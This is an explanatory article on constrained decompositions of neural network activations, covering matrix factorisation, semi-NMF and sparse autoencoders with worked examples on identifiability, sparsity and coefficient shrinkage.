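# Constrained decomposition of neural network activations into interpretable components

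## What is a constrained decomposition, and why are constraints needed?

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. This list is a vector called an activation. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one activation for each token position. An activation can have thousands of entries, and a person usually learns nothing by looking at them one by one. A decomposition rewrites the activation as a weighted sum of other vectors, its parts, in the hope that each part represents something a person can name, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. A constrained decomposition also restricts the weights or the parts, for instance by forbidding negative weights.

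If the decomposition works, it turns an unreadable list of numbers into a statement such as "this activation contains these concepts in these amounts". How trustworthy that statement is depends heavily on the constraints, because without them an activation can be broken into almost any amounts of almost any parts.

### Activations and the basic equation

Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A standard layer adds to it twice, first through an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and then through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Setting aside some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the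 residual stream at any layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far.

Inside the MLP, one matrix maps the residual stream to a longer list. A simple function then acts on each entry of that list separately (the classic choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), and a second matrix maps the result back. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Researchers decompose activations from the residual stream, from the neurons and from the MLP's output, and the equation is the same everywhere:

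x = Dz + b + error

Here x is the activation. D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns d₁, d₂, … are the parts, and z holds one coefficient for each part. The offset b is the same for all activations. Written out, Dz + b is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b, and the error is what remains after subtracting this sum from x. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) starts from this form and adds a penalty on z. A method must find a new z for each activation, and it usually must also learn D and b from a large sample of activations.

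The error term can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) decomposed residual-stream activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. They used sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that learn the parts and the coefficients together, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million parts. On average, fewer than 300 parts had a non-zero coefficient at a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The parts therefore left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

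Templeton and colleagues call the hidden units of their autoencoders "features", a common usage that conflates parts with features. A part is a vector that some method has produced; in a sparse autoencoder, it belongs to a hidden unit, or latent. A feature is a variable that the network itself supposedly represents. A part may not match a feature, so any claim that it does needs evidence.

### Why not read single neurons?

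The simplest dictionary has one part per neuron. D is then the identity matrix, z is the activation, and the error is zero. This dictionary would be enough if each neuron represented only one thing.

Some neurons respond mainly to one kind of thing. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, many early neurons respond to curves and to little else. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

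For the residual stream there is a more basic objection. Multiply every vector in it by some invertible matrix M, and build M⁻¹ into the weights that read from it. The network's outputs stay exactly the same, yet every coordinate now means something else. Nothing in the architecture singles out the original coordinates, so there is no reason to expect them to carry meanings. Elhage and colleagues describe such a space as lacking a privileged basis. MLP neurons do have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. That gives features an incentive to line up with neurons, though no guarantee that they will. (Barez and colleagues note recent findings that MLP neurons are more interpretable than their reputation.)

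The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. It builds on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that each feature has a direction and that an activation is approximately the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too.

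*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show that features can share a dimension with little error if they are rarely on. Take two features that are each either 0 or 1, and store both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is on, a negative h means that the second is on, and two ReLUs can recover them. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is 0, just as when both are off. If each feature is on independently 1% of the time, that happens on one in ten thousand inputs, and the ReLU readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are.

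Elhage and colleagues found something similar when they trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in only two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers could see this because they knew the ground truth, the correct parts and coefficients from which they had built the data. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) traces the rise of sparse autoencoders as an interpretability tool back to this work on superposition.

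The true features of a large language model are unknown, and the case that such models use superposition is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also appear without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on two perpendicular neuron axes, rotating them by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, although the feature directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. They also cite experiments by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons appeared in networks wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. The stricter definition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), which Shi and colleagues adopt, therefore requires that the feature directions themselves overlap and that one decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Barez and colleagues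 still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis, and they treat linear representation as an approximation that holds in some settings.

If the hypothesis is right and the network stores more features than an activation has dimensions, the dictionary needs more columns than there are dimensions. Older tools such as principal component analysis (PCA) can't provide such a dictionary, because they return at most as many components as there are dimensions.

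### Many answers to one equation

Suppose a method has found a dictionary D and coefficients z that reconstruct every activation well. Pick any invertible matrix A, replace the dictionary with DA and replace the coefficients with A⁻¹z. Then

(DA)(A⁻¹z) = D(AA⁻¹)z = Dz

and the reconstruction has not changed at all, for this activation or for any other. *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit* (2021) gives the same argument for matrix factorisation, the family of methods that splits a data table into two smaller ones, and warns that this "rotation problem" generally stands in the way of interpreting the factors PCA returns.

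Suppose the parts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation is (1, 1), which contains one unit of each. If we rotate both parts by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the same activation contains 1.41 units of the first new part and none of the second. Both pairs reconstruct the activation equally well, so we can't use reconstruction error to tell whether it holds two concepts in equal amounts or only one. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to compress the data. But *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) argues that if an underlying model generated the data, explaining the data means finding that model, not just another that fits equally well.

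Fixing the dictionary in advance does not cure the problem if it has more parts than dimensions. Take three parts in two dimensions:

e1 = (1, 0), e2 = (0, 1), e3 = (0.71, 0.71)

Each has length one (0.71 is 1/√2, rounded). For the sake of argument, let e1 stand for French, e2 for legal language and e3 for French legal text. There is already some interference: the activation (1, 0) is pure e1, yet it scores 0.71 when measured along e3. The activation (1, 1) has many exact decompositions, four of which are these:

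| Decomposition of (1, 1) | Non-zero coefficients (L0) | Sum of coefficient sizes (L1) | Smallest coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 + e2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.41·e3 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.71·e3 | 3 | 1.71 | 0.5 |
| 2·e1 + 2·e2 − 1.41·e3 | 3 | 5.41 | −1.41 |

The error is zero in every row. Infinitely many other decompositions also have zero error, because e1 + e2 − 1.41·e3 equals zero. Adding any multiple of that sum to a decomposition changes the coefficients but not the total. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) states the general fact that when a dictionary has more parts than dimensions, every signal has infinitely many representations in it. We can't tell from the equation whether the text is French and legal, French-legal, or very French and very legal with some French-legal taken away.

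Constraints rule out some of the possible decompositions, and they come in three kinds. A non-negativity constraint requires the coefficients, and in some methods also the entries of the parts, to be zero or greater. A sparsity constraint keeps most coefficients at zero by limiting or penalising L0 (the number of non-zero coefficients) or L1 (the sum of their absolute values). A normalisation constraint fixes a scale, for example by giving every part length one or by making the coefficients sum to one.

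In the example, non-negativity rules out 2·e1 + 2·e2 − 1.41·e3 but allows the other three decompositions and every blend of them. Sparsity selects 1.41·e3, whether measured by L0 or L1. The L1 comparison only makes sense because the parts all have length one. If e1 and e2 were twice as long, half a unit of each would rebuild (1, 1). Their L1 would drop to 1, and the sparsest answer by that measure would change from French-legal to French plus legal. Templeton and colleagues guard against this by including each part's length in the penalty.

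Constraints can also narrow the choice of dictionary. Under the pair of parts rotated by 45°, the activation (1, 0) has coefficients 0.71 and −0.71, so requiring non-negative coefficients rules out that pair if the data include (1, 0). A decomposition is identifiable when it is the only one that fits both the data and the constraints, apart from the order and scale of the parts. *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit* notes that non-negativity can make a decomposition identifiable under certain conditions. For sparse methods, *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) puts uniqueness first among the questions that need a positive answer before sparse solutions are useful.

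A unique decomposition can still be wrong. If the network in the example had stored French and legal language as two separate features, then 1.41·e3 would be wrong despite its zero error and perfect sparsity score. A constraint is an assumption about how the network arranges its features, and a good fit is weak evidence that the assumption holds.

### Three claims about a part

When researchers report that a part is "present" in an activation, they can mean that the part helps to reconstruct the activation, that the network represents the corresponding feature, or that the part affects the output. People often confuse these claims, which need different evidence.

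A part's role in reconstruction is the easiest to check, by removing the part from the sum and seeing whether the error grows. Its coefficient then serves as an attribution, a number for how much the part contributes, here to the activation. Other attributions measure contributions to the output, and the two can differ. A part's contribution always depends on the decomposition. In the table above, e3 accounts for all of the activation, half of it or none, depending on the row.

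To say that a network represents a feature is to make a claim about the network, and without ground truth the evidence for it is indirect. Templeton and colleagues tested whether the relevant concept reliably appears in the text whenever a part is active. A good match shows that an observer could read the information from the network, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that suitable networks with random weights already let an observer read off whether any two of their input features are on together, even though the networks were never trained to use that information.

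Testing whether part of an activation causes a change in the output requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activation while the network runs. The experimenter can remove the part's contribution (ablation), add some amount of the part (steering), or exchange it for another part (swapping), and then observe what happens to the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), whose work Shi and colleagues review, ablated neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss (prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, so a neuron can detect French well and still have little effect on the model's predictions.

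Others divide these claims differently. Barez and colleagues include causal relevance in their definition of a feature, so a direction that merely predicts French would not count as one. Shi and colleagues divide the claims more finely, into six levels. The lowest requires only some statistical trace of the feature in the activation, and the highest requires an account that correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to.

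The ambiguity also affects interventions. Ablating e3 from the activation (1, 1) has a different effect under each decomposition. Under e1 + e2 nothing changes, because there is no e3 to remove. Under 1.41·e3 the activation becomes (0, 0), under 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.71·e3 it becomes (0.5, 0.5), and under 2·e1 + 2·e2 − 1.41·e3 it grows to (2, 2). Steering avoids this problem because adding one unit of e3 gives (1.71, 1.71) in every case, but for the same reason it gives no evidence about how much e3 was already there. Successful steering also doesn't show that the direction is the model's only representation of a concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in ways that nobody has found.

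## How does matrix factorisation find parts?

Matrix factorisation learns the dictionary and the coefficients together from a sample of activations. Put n activations side by side as the columns of a matrix A, then look for a dictionary D with k columns and a coefficient matrix Y such that

A ≈ DY

Each column of Y holds the coefficients for one activation, and most of these methods drop the offset b. They minimise ‖A − DY‖², the sum of squared errors over all entries. The user chooses k, usually well below the number of dimensions, so the dictionary normally determines the coefficients. This avoids the ambiguity of three parts in two dimensions, but the rotation problem remains because D and Y are both unknown. Without constraints, the minimisation is essentially PCA, as De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert (2020) note in *Deep Matrix Factorizations*.

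### Sums without subtraction

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which Barez and colleagues credit to Lee and Seung (1999), minimises the same error but requires every entry of D and Y to be zero or greater. The data must also be non-negative, because a sum of non-negative terms can't match a negative value.

The case for NMF is that adding components without subtracting any tends to produce recognisable parts. Suppose the columns of A are photographs of faces, with one entry per pixel. PCA can use a component that looks like a whole face with a moustache, because another component can subtract the moustache where it doesn't belong. NMF can't subtract, so if it uses a part with a moustache to reconstruct a face without one, the moustache remains as an error. A part is therefore most useful if everything in it tends to appear together, which favours small pieces such as eyes and noses.

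Non-negative matrix factorisation tends to find parts, but its constraints don't guarantee this. An image of a whole face is also a list of non-negative numbers, so the constraints allow it as a component.

Finding the best D and Y together is hard (the problem is NP-hard), but it becomes easy if one of them is held still. Algorithms therefore alternate, improving Y for the current D and then D for the current Y. Lee and Seung's method does this by multiplication:

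Y ← Y ⊙ (DᵀA) / (DᵀDY)

D ← D ⊙ (AYᵀ) / (DYYᵀ)

Both ⊙ and the division work entry by entry. In the first rule, DᵀA measures how much each part overlaps with each activation, and DᵀDY measures how much that part overlaps with the current reconstruction. If the first overlap is larger, the reconstruction has too little of the part, and the rule multiplies its coefficient by a number above one. If it is smaller, the coefficient shrinks. Every number in the fraction is non-negative, so no coefficient can become negative, as it could with an ordinary gradient step, which adds or subtracts.

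In a small example, the parts are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activation is (3, 1), and both coefficients start at 1. The parts' overlaps with the activation are 3 and 4, and their overlaps with the reconstruction are 2 and 3, so the coefficients become 3/2 = 1.5 and 4/3 ≈ 1.33. Further rounds bring them towards 2 and 1, the exact answer. For the activation (1, 3), the exact answer would be −2 and 3. The updates can't make a coefficient negative, so they drive the first towards zero and the second towards 2, and the reconstruction approaches (2, 2).

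A drawback of the multiplication is that an entry that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. More generally, alternating only leads to a local minimum, which small changes can't improve but which may not be the best solution.

### PCA and k-means under the same equation

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that several methods for extracting concepts from image classifiers solve this minimisation under different constraints. PCA requires perpendicular parts of length one. K-means, a clustering method, gives each activation a single part with coefficient 1, so each part is the average of its cluster. Sparse autoencoders also fit this scheme. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) likewise treats the constraints as the only difference between these methods.

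Fel and colleagues compared the first three on the penultimate layers of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images per class. On one of the networks, ResNet50, they found:

| Method | Constraint | Relative reconstruction error | Coefficients at zero | Instability across data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular parts of length one | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | No negative entries in D or Y | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
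| K-means | One coefficient is 1, the rest are 0 | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

The order of the errors was the same on the other two networks, but we can infer little from this about which method found the right parts. If the data are non-negative, any k-means solution also satisfies NMF's constraints, and any NMF solution is a candidate for the unconstrained problem that PCA solves. For the same k, the lowest possible error therefore can't be higher for PCA than for NMF, or for NMF than for k-means, whatever the network represents.

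The last column is more informative. It measures how much the parts change when the method runs on different subsets of the images, and PCA's parts changed the most. PCA may also miss parts that hardly vary, such as a dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog, and its reconstructions can contain negative values where the network could never have produced them. K-means is the most stable but can't represent an image as a mixture of concepts. Fel and colleagues prefer NMF because it is more stable than PCA and, unlike K-means, can represent such mixtures.

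### NMF in vision networks

Many image classifiers use ReLU, so their activations are already non-negative, as NMF requires. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) applied NMF to such activations in *CRAFT*. To explain a class such as "chain saw", they collected the images that the network assigned to that class, cut them into crops and recorded each crop's activation, averaged over spatial positions. NMF then produced a small dictionary of parts. They interpreted each part by looking at the crops with the highest coefficients for it, and for "chain saw" the parts seemed to include the engine, the blade and human heads. For a new image, they kept the dictionary fixed and solved only for the non-negative coefficients.

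When a part was hard to interpret, they took the 10% of crops in which it was strongest and factorised their activations again at an earlier layer. To measure how much a part contributes to the output, they scaled its coefficients by random amounts between 0 and 1 and recorded how much the prediction varied. In one example, ResNet50 labelled a picture of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential parts looked like dirt and ski pants, which are both common in pictures of people shovelling.

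The CRAFT paper also tested whether such explanations help people predict the network's decisions on new images. A score of 1 means that people with explanations did no better than people without them. On a task with huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, and the best of the older heatmap methods, which only mark important regions, scored 1.34. CRAFT without its own heatmaps scored 1.38, and ACE, a method based on k-means, scored 1.15. On a task with leaves, CRAFT barely beat the best heatmap method (1.15 against 1.13), and on telling two kinds of fox apart it scored 0.87, worse than no explanation. These results suggest that the parts can be useful, but the scores don't measure whether the amounts are right.

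### Semi-NMF for signed activations

NMF fails on most transformer activations because they contain negative numbers, which a sum of non-negative parts with non-negative coefficients can't produce. Shifting or splitting the data can make every value non-negative, but Barez and colleagues warn that such preprocessing may distort the structure one wants to find.

Semi-NMF, from Ding and colleagues (2010), keeps Y ≥ 0 and lets the entries of D take either sign. The set of activations that a dictionary can then produce is a cone, which contains every sum of the parts with non-negative weights. The dictionary update becomes ordinary least squares, and the coefficient update remains a multiplication. In the version that Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) use in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, the two rules are

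D ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([DᵀA]₊ + [DᵀD]₋Y) / ([DᵀA]₋ + [DᵀD]₊Y) )

Here λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable, [·]₊ keeps the positive entries, and [·]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. The overlaps can now be negative, so the rule moves each negative term to the other side of the fraction. The numerator and denominator are then both non-negative, so Y stays non-negative.

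Semi-NMF also suits the residual stream because it constrains only Y, and that constraint doesn't depend on the residual stream's arbitrary coordinates. If we rotate every activation, we can rotate the dictionary D with them and keep exactly the same Y. NMF also requires D to be non-negative, and a rotation can give the parts negative entries.

The price is that the moustache argument gets weaker. Add the parts (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with coefficient 1, and the result is (2, 0). The second entries have cancelled although neither coefficient is negative. Shafran and colleagues say that semi-NMF retains the interpretability of NMF, but the original argument relied on the absence of any cancellation, so semi-NMF parts need evidence of their own. (There is also a cost to forbidding negative coefficients, since a concept and its opposite may need separate parts.)

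### Parts as groups of neurons

Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to the activations of MLP neurons in language models. They write the factorisation as A ≈ ZY with Y ≥ 0, so their Z is the dictionary and Y holds the coefficients. Each column of Z assigns a weight to every neuron in the layer.

For their main experiments, they asked GPT-4o-mini to write 200 sentences about 20 concepts, ran the sentences through the model under study and recorded the neuron values at every token. They started from random matrices and alternated the two updates. During training, they applied a winner-take-all rule that kept the 1% of entries in each column of Z with the largest absolute values (5% in GPT-2, which has fewer neurons) and set the others to zero. Each part is therefore a small group of weighted neurons.

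This sparsity is in the dictionary, not the coefficients. It limits how many neurons make up each part, but reconstructing an activation may still require many parts.

The MLP's second matrix turns each group into a direction in the residual stream, the weighted sum of what its neurons write there. The rows of Y show which tokens gave rise to each part. In Llama-3.1-8B, one part had its highest coefficients on forms of "resonate" and another on phrases about implementing or establishing something.

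The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of 100, 200, 300 and 400 parts. For concept detection, GPT-4o-mini described each part from its strongest tokens, then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. A part's similarity to a sentence is the highest cosine between the part and any token's activation in that sentence. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the part's average similarity to the fitting sentences to its average similarity to the neutral ones. More than 75% of the parts scored above zero. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithms are natural, similarity to the fitting sentences was about 20 times similarity to the neutral ones in the first layer, but only 1.6 times in the last.

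These scores were comparable to or better than those of Llamascope and Gemmascope, two public collections of sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. They were also better than those of new autoencoders that the researchers trained on the same sentences with 100 latents each. The researchers trained 252 of these in search of good settings but report that training was unstable with so few latents and so little data, so this second comparison is not a fair test of what autoencoders can do. Llamascope and Gemmascope don't have that problem, but the researchers scored a random sample of 100 of their latents per layer, each on its own description, so the methods were tested on different concepts.

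The detection score leaves a bigger gap for the central question. It compares the activation with one part at a time and never uses the coefficients for the new sentences, so a part can pass the test even if Y gives the wrong amounts.

In the steering test, the model continued the prompt "I think that" while the researchers amplified one part. They tried seven strengths and both signs, with eight continuations for each. GPT-4o-mini rated every continuation from 0 to 2 on both how clearly it expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and the researchers kept the best result for each part. Semi-NMF beat both kinds of autoencoder at every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on sentences without a concept from the average on sentences with it.

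The effects were modest in absolute terms, however. The harmonic mean of the concept and fluency scores, which can be at most 2, averaged 0.10 in Llama's first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23. GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample of 50 examples (rank correlation 0.8).

Allowing both signs also doesn't match the decomposition. A part can get a good steering score because *subtracting* it produces the concept, but it only appears in Y with a positive weight. In the later layers, the researchers also took each part's description from the words that it most directly promotes or suppresses in the output, so a good score there partly reflects how they chose the description. They did this for every method, so it doesn't explain why semi-NMF scored better, but it makes the scores weaker evidence that a part was present in the original activation.

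The winner-take-all threshold seems to matter more for steering than for detection. Keeping 1% of the neurons gave the best average steering score in every layer of Llama, though all the scores in the first layer were within 0.05 of each other. Keeping 10% gave higher detection scores in four of the six layers, but the differences were small compared with the spread between parts, so they are not a strong reason to choose either setting.

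### Shared neurons for the days of the week

The study's most direct causal evidence comes from parts that Shafran and colleagues found for the days of the week. They compared which neurons had the largest weights in each part. The seven parts shared a core of neurons and overlapped little with other parts chosen at random. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays.

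They then amplified groups of these neurons in GPT-2 Large after the prompt "I think that" and measured the change in the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next word. Amplifying the shared core raised the logits for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that belonged to only one day raised that day's logit, by amounts ranging from 0.5 for Tuesday to 4.5 for Thursday. It also lowered the logits for the other days in 40 of 42 cases. In the other two cases, Thursday's neurons slightly raised the logit for Wednesday, and Saturday's slightly raised the logit for Sunday.

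This is good evidence that the factorisation found groups of neurons that affect the output in the expected way. It also gives a concrete reason why a neuron can respond to several things, since a neuron in the core belongs to the groups for all seven days. It doesn't show how much "Monday" a given activation contains, because the researchers amplified the groups and did not test the coefficients.

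To see whether such hierarchies are common, the researchers factorised activations from 873 sentences into 500 parts, then factorised those parts into 200 broader ones. They measured what share of the words a narrow part promotes most were also among the 50 words its broader "parent" promotes most. The average was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen parents. They see this as strong evidence that the hierarchy belongs to the network. I would expect a good deal of overlap even if it didn't, because the second factorisation rebuilds each narrow part from a sum that includes its parent, and comparing with random parents doesn't control for that.

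### One word at a time in multimodal models

Semi-NMF also works on models that combine images and text. In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) studied a captioning model that feeds the output of an image encoder into OPT-6.7B, a language model with 32 layers. For each of eight words, including "dog", "bus", "baby" and "cake", they collected images whose model-generated and human captions both contained the word. They took the residual-stream activation at the point where the model predicts the word, and learned a separate dictionary of 20 parts for each word.

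Their objective adds a sparsity penalty on the coefficients:

‖A − DY‖² + λ‖Y‖₁, with Y ≥ 0 and no part longer than 1

The limit on length guards against the scaling problem with L1 described earlier. Parekh and colleagues expect only a few concepts in each activation. Shafran and colleagues put the sparsity in the dictionary instead, expecting only a few neurons in each part, so the two studies make rather different assumptions under the name "semi-NMF".

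Parekh and colleagues interpreted each part by looking at the five images with the highest coefficients for it and at the words it promotes when multiplied by the model's output matrix. Other methods tie the parts to words from the start. Each of Parekh and colleagues' dictionaries is learned from activations that all lead to the same word, such as "dog", so its 20 parts describe variation among pictures of dogs rather than everything the model can represent.

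### Choosing the number of parts

None of these methods determines the number of parts, k. Shafran and colleagues found that detection scores generally improved as k grew, but in layer 12 of Gemma they fell. The researchers suggest that k may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts in that layer. Without labelled concepts, a user would have trouble telling whether a new part captures a real distinction or is a fragment of an old part.

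Different starting points may also lead to different local minima. Shafran and colleagues compared random starts with starts based on k-means and on singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA. The average scores were similar, although k-means starts took about 1,500 rounds to converge and random starts about 3,300. Similar averages are weak evidence that the decomposition is unique, because two runs can have the same average score and still contain different parts. For NMF, uniqueness requires further conditions, such as examples that contain only one part.

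Scale is the other open problem. The benchmarks stopped at 400 parts, while the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had millions. Four hundred parts can't cover a layer in superposition, even if they describe a small set of sentences well. Barez and colleagues, who include Shafran and Geva, describe semi-NMF as competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations and say that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited.

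## How do sparse autoencoders find parts, and what does sparsity distort?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn dictionaries with many more parts than the activations have dimensions, so each activation can be decomposed exactly in infinitely many ways. SAEs use sparsity to select among these decompositions, so the sparsity rule affects both which parts appear in an activation and how large their coefficients are.

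### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Its first half, the encoder, computes the coefficients from the activation:

z = ReLU(Wx + c)

W has one row for each latent, and c holds one offset for each. A latent's coefficient is the overlap between the activation and its row of W, plus its offset, or zero if that sum is negative. The second half, the decoder, is the usual weighted sum:

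x̂ = Dz + b

Training adjusts W, c, D and b together, over millions of activations, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. It is the sum of the coefficients, which equals their L1 norm because none of them is negative. The penalty only works if the lengths of the parts are also constrained.

Each latent has a row in W, which detects the part, and a column in D, which the part adds to the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) forced the two vectors to be equal because they expected the same direction to detect a feature and to define it. Templeton and colleagues learned the vectors separately, which lets a latent detect one direction and add another.

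### Ways to enforce sparsity

Suppose that, before the ReLU, the encoder computes the values 2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5 for four latents. The common designs turn them into different coefficients:

| Design | Coefficients | Source of the sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 2, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | The penalty lowers all coefficients during training |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 2, 0.9, 0, 0 | Values below a learned threshold become zero |
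| TopK, k = 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | Only the k largest values remain |
| BatchTopK, k = 1 | Depends on the batch | Only the largest values in the whole batch remain |

BatchTopK limits the average number of parts per activation to k. For example, take k = 1 and a batch of two activations, where the second has the values 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and −1. BatchTopK keeps the two largest of all eight values, which are 2 and 0.9. Both belong to the first activation, so it gets two parts and the second gets none. After training, researchers replace this rule with a single threshold for all latents, so that an activation's coefficients no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

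Zhu and colleagues show that the first three designs correspond to different penalties. Given the encoder's values, each returns the non-negative coefficients that best balance closeness to those values against a penalty. An L1 penalty subtracts a constant from every value, an L0 penalty produces JumpReLU's threshold, and a hard limit on L0 produces TopK. (Signed variants drop the non-negativity.)

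Matryoshka SAEs change the loss instead. They reconstruct the activation using only the first 128 latents, for example, then only the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary, and add up the errors. This favours general concepts in the early latents and works with any of the rules above.

### One pass or a search

A standard algorithm for finding sparse coefficients for a fixed dictionary starts with all coefficients at zero. It then repeatedly compares the reconstruction with the activation, corrects the coefficients and applies the sparsity rule. Zhu and colleagues show that an SAE's encoder has the same form as the first round alone, with learned weights in place of the dictionary's own.

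The difference matters when parts overlap. For example, the activation (2, 1) is e1 + 1.41·e3, and its overlaps with e1, e2 and e3 are 2, 1 and 2.12. If the encoder uses these overlaps as coefficients and keeps the top two, it returns 2·e1 + 2.12·e3, which adds up to (3.5, 1.5). The sum is too large because each coefficient is computed without subtracting the other part's contribution. Matching pursuit, a classical search method, avoids this error. It picks e3 first and subtracts its contribution, which leaves (0.5, −0.5). It then picks e1 and refits both coefficients, which recovers the original values of 1 and 1.41.

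Training the encoder's weights reduces such errors, but a single linear map followed by a threshold can't repeat the search for every activation. Finding the best k parts is NP-hard, so the classical methods are approximations too. Even so, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) cites several studies that kept a trained dictionary, replaced the encoder with one of these methods and got better reconstructions. This difference in reconstruction quality is called the "amortisation gap", and it means that a coefficient can be wrong even if every part in the dictionary is right. A search doesn't guarantee the right coefficients either, since 2·e1 + e2 also reconstructs (2, 1) exactly with two parts.

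### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They had a language model describe each part and then predict, from the description, where the part would be active. In the early layers, these predictions were much more accurate for SAE parts than for PCA parts or single coordinates, but there was little improvement in the final layer.

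Also in 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer, and eight months later Templeton and colleagues reported results on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the 34 million latents in their largest SAE were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The following month, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues described a GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents, only 7% of which were dead, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining error.

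The method's reputation has since become more mixed. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites two studies from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models and detecting concepts. Researchers still use SAEs widely. Mendoza-Smith calls them a central tool, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK SAEs to study how language models reason. Several recent papers, including *Feature Hedging*, try to explain why SAEs fall short, and most of the problems they identify result from the training loss.

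### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes coefficients too small even if the parts are right. Take a single part of length one and an activation that contains x units of it. With coefficient z, the loss is

(x − z)² + λz

Its derivative is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. For x = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best coefficient is 0.9. It has a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19, which is lower than the total of 0.2 for the correct value of 1, where the error is zero and the penalty is 0.2.

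The penalty subtracts the same 0.1 from every coefficient, however large it is. Coefficients of 1 and 0.2 become 0.9 and 0.1, so a ratio of 5 to 1 becomes 9 to 1, whereas shrinking both by 10% would keep the ratio at 5 to 1. Coefficients below 0.1 become zero.

TopK and JumpReLU avoid this bias because they leave the values they keep unchanged. Gao and colleagues give this as one reason for choosing TopK. But coefficients can also shrink without an L1 penalty, so *Thinking vs. NoThinking* is too optimistic in claiming that TopK lets the SAE learn "precise feature strengths".

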